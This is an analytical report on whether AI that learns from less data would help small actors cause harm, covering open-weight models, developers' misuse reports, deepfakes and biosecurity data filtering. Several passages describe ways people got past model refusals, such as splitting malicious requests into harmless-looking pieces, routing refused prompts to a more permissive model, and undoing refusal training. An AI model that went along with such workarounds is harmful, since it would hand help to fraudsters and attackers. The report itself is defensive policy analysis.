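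Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month delay can mean a large difference in ability.

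These averages may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, and some providers may run them badly.

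A lag of a few months can also hide a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60.

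The companies that catch up this quickly, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, have large budgets and experienced staff, so their speed is almost no guide to how soon a criminal group could train such a model itself. The group benefits because these companies release their finished models for free. How long it waits therefore depends on when a company decides to publish, and the wait could grow considerably if the fastest followers stopped releasing their parameters.

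### Catching up by copying answers

Patel thinks data explains why followers are so close behind the leaders. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that a competitor can use a leader's public service to distil much of what the leader paid experts to teach its model, but not the leader's training tricks. If those tricks had driven most of the recent progress, he reasons, followers would be much more than four months behind.

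The short lag fits this explanation, but it could also have other causes. Researchers change companies, developers publish some of their methods, and several teams may find the same improvement independently. Chinese developers also spend a great deal on their own training. Separating these causes would require knowing how much of a follower's training data came from a competitor's model, or seeing whether the lag grew when a leader restricted access to its model's answers.

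Even where distillation works, it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's essay on spending describes its effect as mostly one of access, since a model trained on another model's answers moves towards that model's level and doesn't extend the frontier much. Distillation therefore suits an actor who only needs to pass a threshold that the leader has already passed.

Better data efficiency would make distillation cheaper. If a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each were enough to transfer a skill, a follower would need two million tokens, which cost $1.20 at DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash. The developer of a leading model would charge more, but money would no longer be much of an obstacle. A thousand requests would also be much harder to distinguish from ordinary use than ten million. The follower could still copy only the answers that the leading model would give.

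AI that learns from far less data would also reduce the cost of expert data for those who don't copy. Suppose a developer pays 300 specialists $20,000 each, or $6 million in total, to teach a model one skill. A method that needed a hundredth of the examples might cut this to $60,000, which a small company or a wealthy criminal group could afford. A large developer with $600 million to spend could go from teaching 100 skills to teaching 10,000, if it could find that many worth teaching. Its models would still have far more skills than a small actor's, but that would offer little protection against someone who needed only one harmful skill and could find the specialists to teach it.

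Large developers might still gain a new advantage from their customers. A model that could learn a job from a few examples could learn from the work it does every day, including rare problems and internal procedures that no outside expert has written down. The developers with the most customers would collect the most experience, within the limits of their contracts and privacy law. Competitors could copy some of the resulting skills from the model's answers, but only if they knew what to ask. A lead built this way could last longer than one built on hired experts, particularly in specialised business tasks that public tests don't cover.

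## How do small malicious actors get AI capabilities today?

A fraud ring that wants an AI system to write persuasive messages can buy access to a commercial model, or download an open-weight model and run it unchanged, without collecting any training data. If neither works well enough, it can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own examples. It would need trillions of tokens only if it trained a model from scratch. The argument that data efficiency would increase misuse depends on the assumption that a lack of data keeps small actors from dangerous capabilities, which is false wherever they can already get the same capability more easily.

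| Route | Data the actor must supply | Rough cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | None beyond the prompt | $0.60 per million tokens of output from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash | Refusals, monitoring and bans |
| Open-weight model, unchanged | None beyond the prompt | One gaming card, or about $13,200 a month for four rented H200s | The model may refuse or lack the skill |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | Tens to thousands of examples | Tens of dollars and up | Finding good examples |
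| Model trained from scratch | 1.4 trillion tokens for a model like Chinchilla | $1.1 million for the training run | Data, chips and expertise |

Current open-weight models far surpass Chinchilla, so anyone with $1.1 million to spend on training would do better to download one. Greater data efficiency would make training from scratch easier, but a small actor would have reason to do so only to get a capability that every available model lacked or refused to use on the actor's behalf.

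### What developers see on their own services

Companies that sell access to models publish reports on the misuse they detect. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began these reports, and October 2025. Most of the people behind them already had a business or a campaign and added AI to it. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams, fake legal services and coordinated influence campaigns among the cases from February 2026. None of these schemes requires a model with unusual knowledge.

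Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives the largest set of figures, covering 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (working deeper into a network after breaking in). The least skilled actors used nearly as many distinct attack techniques as the most skilled, averaging about 16 compared with about 20.

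The share of actors whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers become more dangerous. The rise might also reflect changes in which accounts the company caught, since it used its own scoring system and rated only accounts with enough detail to assess.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how people obtained access. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Other users bought access from resellers that served countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The operator of one reseller platform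 was back within days of being banned.

Some actors used several models. A Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, designed a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. In countries where Anthropic offers no service, developers built a platform for life scientists and set it up to send prompts to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found people using different models at different stages of an operation.

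The clearest example of a small actor training its own model comes from a team of Russian freelancers developing a swarm of attack drones. According to Anthropic, they rented graphics chips and trained an image classifier to tell Russian equipment from enemy equipment, using combat footage from Ukraine that they had scraped from the internet. A lack of data doesn't seem to have limited them, partly because a classifier for one narrow task needs far less data than a language model. They relied on Claude for much of the software around the classifier.

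These reports show that malicious actors misuse commercial AI services, but they can't show how common this route is compared with others. All 832 accounts used Claude because Anthropic can ban only its own customers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no record with the developer. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the reports leave out anyone who evaded both. It chose the September cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical.

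Changes in the number of banned accounts can also be misleading. Better detection would raise the number even if crime stayed the same, and better blocking might push criminals towards open-weight models, lowering the number while the harm continued. In the September report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian actor but caught less when the actor split the work into harmless-looking pieces. An actor who faces that many refusals has a reason to look for a model that doesn't refuse. Investigators who start from a crime could in principle identify any of the four routes, but reports of attacks rarely name the model involved.

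### What someone could do with a small free model

*Small models, big threats* (January 2026), by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, estimates what a person could do with modest hardware and free models. Puri first collected the results of more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

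That year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri last consulted many of the paper's online sources. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests. There is still little doubt about the general trend, which matters for misuse because smaller models run on cheaper hardware.

Developers often make small models more capable by training them on much more text or on the answers of larger models. A small model that improves in these ways has used more data than its predecessor, so its improvement doesn't show a gain in data efficiency. Some of the spread of capabilities to home computers has therefore come from large companies training on abundant data and then giving away the resulting models.

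Puri next estimated the computing power behind several kinds of harm, basing the scale of each on a real case where possible. In 2015, criminals posing as employees of Ubiquiti, a network-equipment company, cost the company more than $46 million. Around the 2016 Brexit referendum, some 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. The other scenarios were producing 100,000 fake nude images in a month and making a live phone call in a cloned voice. Puri divided each scenario into the texts, images and sound clips it would require, measured how much computing an older data-centre chip needed to produce each item, and repeated the calculation under many different assumptions.

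Most of the estimates fell within the capacity of a single Nvidia V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimates. Buying the output would be cheaper still for text-only campaigns. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, the 65,000 messages would cost $3.90 if each took 100 tokens. Ten emails of 500 tokens to each of about 1,000 Ubiquiti employees would cost $3.

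These figures make it very unlikely that a lack of computing power would stop anyone from running such a campaign, but they don't show that the campaign would work. Puri assumes that the criminals already control the email accounts they need, and the simulation leaves out how someone would create 13,000 social media accounts, keep them from being suspended, or move stolen money. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign both took place before modern language models existed. A model could save later criminals a lot of writing and let them work in languages they don't speak, but the simulation doesn't measure how much more they would earn.

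Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns. The paper cites experiments on individual pieces of content. People recognised fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and did about as well with synthetic speech. Political messages from a language model with seven billion parameters were about as persuasive as those from many larger ones. A convincing message is only one part of a successful fraud, but these experiments suggest that small free models can already supply that part.

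### Why a thousand examples can be enough

Data efficiency affects fine-tuning most directly, because that is the stage where a small actor has to find examples. Two projects from early 2025 tested how few examples could make a language model much better at mathematics. Both used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, and in *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817. The hardest test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

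| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 |
| Questions in the original pool | 59,029 | Tens of millions |
| AIME score before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| AIME score afterwards | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| Score on 500 other competition problems before | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| Score on those problems afterwards | 93.0% | 94.8% |

The gains are large, but some of the figures need careful reading. The two teams report different starting scores for the same model on the same exam. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and s1 improved from 8 correct answers to 17. Two of the nine additional correct answers came from adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to finish its reasoning, which made it continue and sometimes correct a mistake. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that the apparent benefit of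 longer reasoning in s1 came mainly from cutting the reasoning short in the comparison runs. This weakens the s1 team's claim about thinking time but doesn't affect the improvement from 8 to 15 correct answers, which came from fine-tuning.

The abstract of *LIMO* describes an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1% on the AIME. The 6.5% is the score of a version of the model that Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples, which made it worse than the original. The gain over the original is about 41 points instead of 51. The failure of the larger dataset means that bad examples can undo some of what a model already knows.

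Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. That would cost $19 at the rental rate used earlier, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. Alibaba had already pretrained the underlying 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 18 trillion tokens. That takes roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6.6 million in rented H100s, or about 350,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

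Ye and colleagues tested how much this head start mattered by giving the same 817 examples to an older Qwen model with the same design and number of parameters, which Alibaba had pretrained on less and poorer mathematical material. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on the AIME, while the newer model scored 57.1%. The newer model seems to have learned from the examples how to use mathematics from its pretraining, by working in small steps and checking its answers. The s1 examples also support this explanation. Only 53.6% of their solutions were correct, according to the s1 team's automatic grader, so the s1 model can't have been learning mainly by memorising right answers.

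The small datasets also took a lot of work to build. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples by generating solutions to all 59,029 questions with one of Google's Gemini models, then using other models to remove the easy questions and select from the rest across 50 subjects. Training on all 59,000 examples did not do substantially better than training on these 1,000, but training on 1,000 chosen at random did much worse. A similar Qwen model trained on 800,000 examples from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did better than s1, scoring 72.6% on the AIME. A thousand well-chosen examples therefore produced much of the possible improvement, but not all of it.

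A criminal can download these examples and the finished models for free. Using the same method to teach a model a harmful skill would be harder. Gemini solves mathematics problems for anyone, but a commercial model would usually refuse to write a thousand worked examples of a serious crime, and no public archive of test questions exists for most crimes. The base model would also need the relevant knowledge, which it may lack if its developers excluded that material from pretraining. These obstacles matter little for fraud, because ordinary text is full of persuasive writing and open-weight models are already good at producing it. Better data efficiency would most help actors who have a few genuine examples and no way to generate more.

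### Faces and voices

Imitating a particular person is this kind of task, since only real recordings show what that person looks and sounds like. The amount of material needed has also fallen sharply, which makes synthetic media the best historical test of the argument. Google's Tacotron 2, a speech system from 2017, learned one speaker's voice from about 24 hours of recordings. In 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E imitated a new voice from a three-second recording. The first widely used face-swapping programs typically needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of a face. In 2019, researchers at Samsung demonstrated a system that could animate a new person's head from 32 frames, about as many as in a second of video. It could also work from a single picture, though more frames gave a better likeness.

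The newer systems needed so little data from each person because they had already learned from many others. VALL-E had trained on 60,000 hours of speech, and Samsung's system on videos of thousands of faces. Once a developer releases a system like this, it works like the fixed bonus in Tucker and colleagues' model and most helps people with almost no data of their own.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing free image generators, for versions that uploaders had labelled as depicting celebrities. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a base model's output without altering the model itself. Some creators reported using around 200 pictures of the person, but many said they had used as few as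 20. Training could take about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Hawkins and colleagues examined two families of image models on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for all kinds of AI models. They identified roughly 2,080 versions that imitated real people, 96% of them women. Most of the hundred most-downloaded celebrity models imitated actresses or musicians, but one person in the wider collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers found no sign that the people depicted had consented. Many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use, although Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people.

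None of these figures measures the number of harmful images or victims. One download might lead to thousands of pictures or none, and some users presumably wanted harmless ones. But the study couldn't include models that people trained and used privately, and those may well be the most likely to be used against someone the user knows.

### How much did data efficiency contribute?

A falling need for data probably didn't cause most of the increase, because the number of pictures needed was already small before the increase began and hardly fell afterwards. In 2022, Google's DreamBooth method could teach an image generator a new subject from three to five pictures. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai started in November of that year and reached almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues think efficient fine-tuning was the main cause of the increase, partly because so many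 of the models are low-rank adapters. Adapters mainly save memory and computing power rather than reducing the number of pictures needed.

A better free base model is one likely cause of the jump in uploads in August 2024. That month, the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, which made more realistic images than earlier open models and was easy to customise. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but it fits that explanation much better than a sudden change in the number of pictures needed to make an adapter. Video tutorials and a growing community of users could also have contributed.

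Ready-made tools can spread this kind of abuse even when users don't train a model. DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned a single ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and its users needed no knowledge of AI. According to Puri, people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies kept circulating after the original disappeared.

How models are distributed also matters. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined by hand, Civitai hosted 1,884 models that imitated real people and Hugging Face hosted only 197, although anyone could have made a model for either site with the same base models and number of pictures. The sites attract different users and the researchers filtered each site's models differently, so the sites' rules can't explain the whole difference. But Civitai strictly forbids models that produce photorealistic images of children, and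 the researchers found none there. Websites can evidently limit what people share publicly, even if they can't control what people make privately.

Data efficiency has probably had its greatest effect on who can become a victim. Even the early methods could have imitated a famous actress, who has thousands of photographs online, but a method that needed that many would have been useless against most pupils and office workers, who may have only twenty. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Someone skilled with Photoshop could make such pictures long before AI, but free models and simple apps let many more people make them.

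The same reasoning applies to voices. Very few people have 24 hours of clear speech online, but anyone who has posted a video may have three seconds. The amount of resulting fraud is harder to estimate. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. *Small models, big threats* presents that 25% as the share of Americans affected, which is too high because one victim can have many acquaintances. People may also be wrong about whether a caller's voice was artificial.

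Losses reported to the police are more reliable, but they include frauds that used no AI. American businesses lost $2.9 billion in 2023 to criminals who impersonated colleagues or suppliers by email, according to FBI figures that Puri cites, and the Ubiquiti case shows how profitable such frauds already were in 2015. A breakdown by method would be more useful for judging the effect of data efficiency. Cheap voice cloning makes it much easier for a criminal to pretend to be someone's daughter on the phone, but a criminal who pretends to work for a bank can use any voice that sounds professional, so a system that learns from three seconds of speech adds very little.

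## Does withholding sensitive data still protect if systems learn from little?

The most dangerous knowledge in biology is only a tiny part of what people have recorded, unlike the persuasive writing that fraudsters need. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material from their pretraining data, a practice called data filtering. Some scientists also want to restrict outsiders' access to the most sensitive datasets.

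Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor or block what users ask. Developers often train these models to refuse dangerous questions, but users can usually undo that training easily because the knowledge is still in the parameters. If a model never learned the material, someone would have to find it and train the model on it. How well filtering protects therefore depends on how much data that would take, which data-efficient learning reduces.

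### A language model that never read about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, the researchers listed technical terms and removed every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those that looked harmless. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

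The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version that hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't fall.

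O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on relevant scientific text to see how long they would stay ignorant. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. The researchers concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms and that more computing would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. However, they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

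If data is the main obstacle, the safeguard is especially vulnerable to progress in data efficiency. The 300 million token figure applies to the learning methods of 2025. If training became ten times as data-efficient, 30 million tokens might have the same effect. An open-weight model could therefore become less safe after its release even though the model itself hadn't changed, and its developer couldn't recall the copies.

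Greater data efficiency can also make filtering less protective, because no filter catches everything. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 hazardous documents and the filter misses 1% of them, leaving 100. A model that learned a hundred times as much from each document could gain as much from those 100 as a current model gains from all 10,000. A developer who kept all the text to build a better model would therefore weaken the filter's protection. A developer who instead trained on a random hundredth of the text would include, on average, one of the 100 missed documents, so the filter would protect as well as before. Because that developer needs less text, they could also discard anything doubtful and check the rest more carefully.

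The experiment is also limited because its models were weaker than commercial open-weight models of the same size, and because a test of facts doesn't measure the ability to cause harm. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, although a person who already has that information gains less from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could use this ability by keeping the knowledge in a separate library that the model can access only for trusted users.

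Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but less well for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, their models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. Filtering would therefore do little against fraud, which mostly needs fluent, persuasive writing.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

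Some biological models learn from genomes or proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened both the model's grasp of human viruses' genomes and its predictions about them. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from its open version, with similar results.

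Later assessments, however, together indicate that such exclusions are not a reliable safeguard on their own against someone who has the missing data and modest resources. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied protein models.

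Maiwald and colleagues give the clearest measurement of what excluding data achieves, because they trained matching models with and without the viral data. They used one design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. Filtering therefore removed almost two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and practically none of the improvement on other proteins. However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the team trained each model only once.

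In the same experiment, models needed data from a given viral family to predict its proteins well, and data from other families was a poor substitute. Larger models learned more from each example, yet they needed more examples to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size because filtering had set them back further. This is some evidence that a better learner does not always need fewer examples to match an equally good one trained on all the data. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to help cause harm, and a better learner should reach that fixed level with less data.

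### When would the safeguard fail?

Suppose restoring a missing ability takes *n* = 10,000 examples with current methods, and the public can get only *m* = 500. If a new method needs only 1/*a* as many examples, the safeguard fails once the gain *a* reaches *n*/*m*, which here is 20. The table shows how the required gain changes with the number of public examples, and how long the protection would last if data efficiency doubled every year.

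| Public examples | Gain at which the safeguard fails | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 times | 1 year |
| 500 | 20 times | 4.3 years |
| 50 | 200 times | 7.6 years |
| 5 | 2,000 times | 11 years |
| 0 | No gain is enough | No limit |

Each 90% cut in the public examples adds a little over three years of protection, but a single breakthrough could erase several of those periods at once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a 17.5-fold gain when adapting a model to mathematics, which would almost be enough in the second row. However, that experiment used billions of tokens, and the same gain may not be possible with a few hundred examples.

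The result is different when a system gets a fixed bonus from what it learned elsewhere, as in Tucker and colleagues' model. If related material is worth *c* examples, the safeguard fails once *m* + *c* reaches *n*. A large enough bonus could defeat the safeguard even with no public examples. The bonus seems to have been small in the protein experiment, since data from one viral family helped little with another. A model that reasoned well about biology in general might get a much larger one.

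The example treats all data as interchangeable, but fifty careful measurements might be more useful than 5,000 routine ones. It also assumes that someone knows *n*. According to Maiwald and colleagues, no benchmark yet connects scores on their kind of test with actual biological risk, so neither developers nor regulators can say how many examples would be too many.

### Restricting the data itself

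If filtering fails once outsiders have enough data, governments could try to keep that data from them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of data about pathogens. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

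| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive and escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
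| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

BDL-0 data would stay open, and the controls would tighten with each level. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive data. Approved researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records in this way. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data.

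Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed this framework. According to the abstract in *Science*, however, the researchers endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI, and the new proposal expands on that appeal's call for access controls.

The restrictions would apply only to new data, because nobody can take back what is already online. In the example above, they would keep *m* at 500 but would not reduce it. Suppose laboratories would otherwise publish another 500 useful examples every year, and data efficiency doubles annually. The safeguard would fail after about two and a half years without the restrictions and after 4.3 years with them. For a kind of experiment that nobody has published yet, *m* starts at zero, and the restrictions could protect for much longer.

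The scheme assumes, as Bloomfield and colleagues openly state, that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. They think measurements of what viruses do matter most, because living cells are too complex and noisy to reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. But they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models became much better at drawing such conclusions from ordinary data, the scheme's levels would need revision. The protein experiment supports the assumption for now, but only for one model design.

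Access controls also hinder legitimate science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how its mutations affected antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would address most of the problem, but data released in an emergency would stay public afterwards, and future methods might extract more from it than anyone expected.

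Controls on models could help where the data is already public. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking who users are and giving them access according to each tool's risk. This can't work once someone has downloaded the model. Neither withholding data nor controlling access to models would do much about a government with its own laboratories and private datasets, so both are better suited to stopping small actors.

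### What an efficient learner still can't learn

Greater data efficiency doesn't help a system learn a task if it has no examples to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds on this point to argue that AI systems that automated AI research inside a data centre would not quickly become superhuman at everything else. In his view, most skills take practice, and for most tasks the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Training a model on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write compellingly about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is an exception, because the code that people leave online is the work itself. Reed admits that his claim about the data that companies have is partly a guess.

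Biology fits his description well. Much of a laboratory worker's skill is unwritten. Good datasets are also scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a chapter of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Filling the gaps requires new experiments. A model can suggest what a change to an organism might do, but if nobody has tried anything similar, only an experiment can confirm the prediction.

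The best reply to Reed is that people also start unfamiliar jobs without a record of how to do them, and learn as they go. An AI system that learned as fast from its own experience wouldn't need the data in advance. Reed answers that developers couldn't design or test such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. This is a reasonable objection for a system confined to a data centre, but companies whose customers use their models for all kinds of work have plenty of real problems to test on. Reed also expects progress to come from wide use of AI in the economy. EfficientZero V2, which learned Atari games from two hours of play, shows that a system can start with no records.

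That program could practise easily and saw its score at once. Withholding data gives little protection when a harmful skill can be practised in the same way. Someone developing an attack on software can run it thousands of times against a copy of the target and see whether it worked. A fraudster can send many versions of a message and see which ones people answer. In biology, by contrast, each attempt takes materials, equipment and often weeks of work. A system that needed ten experiments instead of a thousand would save an established laboratory a great deal of time, but someone without a laboratory still couldn't run them.

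### Defenders with few samples

Defenders often have too little data as well. Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026), in *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*, explain that companies developing drugs and vaccines plan around known diseases and steady demand, while new outbreaks and deliberate attacks are unpredictable. When a new pathogen appears, doctors may have only a handful of samples. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to recognise the pathogen reliably with current methods, and hospitals collect 20 a day. The model would be ready after 50 days, or after two and a half days with a method that needed one-twentieth of the data. If cases doubled every week, they would increase roughly a hundredfold in the 47 days between.

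Biological models can also help detect threats. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applies Evo 2 to metagenomic data, which comes from the mixed genetic material of all the organisms in a sample. The researchers share their code and data only on request, after a review, because of the risk of misuse.

Such arrangements can give defenders more data than attackers. In the earlier example, an approved laboratory could train on all 10,000 examples, while an outsider had 500. A twentyfold gain in data efficiency would bring the outsider up to the laboratory's present level and give the laboratory the equivalent of 200,000 examples. The laboratory's better model would help most with detection, where results can be used immediately, and less with vaccines, which still have to go through trials and manufacturing.

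## What else stands between a capable model and serious harm?

Someone who wants to cause serious harm may lack skill, materials, money or a way to reach victims, as well as data. Data-efficient learning would leave many of these shortages in place, which is the main argument against expecting it to increase misuse. The argument is much stronger for biological weapons, which require a laboratory, than for hacking, which can be done almost entirely on a computer.

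### The ladder to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the problem to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, and a higher gate doesn't necessarily mean a worse harm. The rungs are the things the actor needs, such as expertise, equipment, materials and access. A state or an established criminal group starts with many rungs in place. AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting. It can explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges or uranium.

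AI matters most to people who lack only what it supplies. Suppose a project needs knowledge, practical skill and materials, and the chances of having each are independent. An experienced technician has a 90% chance of managing the practical work and a 90% chance of getting the materials, but only a 10% chance of working out what to do. A beginner has a 10% chance at all three. The technician's overall chance of success is 8.1% and the beginner's is 0.1%. If an AI model raises the chance of having the knowledge to 90% for both, the technician's overall chance rises to 73% and the beginner's to 0.9%. Both chances are now nine times as high, but the technician's has risen by 65 percentage points and the beginner's by less than one.

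If the technician and the beginner can already download that model, a more data-efficient one can add little. Even perfect knowledge would raise the technician's chance only to 81% and the beginner's to 1%.

However, these barriers may not be independent. A system that helps someone steal money also helps them pay for equipment, and one that can do a specialist's work reduces the number of people they have to recruit. A general improvement in AI could therefore lower several barriers at once.

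The table applies the idea to four kinds of harm. An input binds if a lack of it keeps a small actor from causing the harm.

| Input | Fraud and harassment | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Mass persuasion | Would better learning relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rarely binds | Binds for rare, poorly documented systems | Binds where experimental data is scarce or restricted | Binds for languages with little text | Yes |
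| Training compute | Doesn't bind | Binds only if no available model is good enough | Binds for large specialised models | Doesn't bind | Only if the method also saves compute |
| Compute to run the model | Doesn't bind | Rarely binds, at up to a few hundred dollars a run | Rarely binds | Rarely binds | Very little |
| Skill | Binds weakly | Binds, but less than it did | Binds strongly, especially in the laboratory | Binds weakly | Partly |
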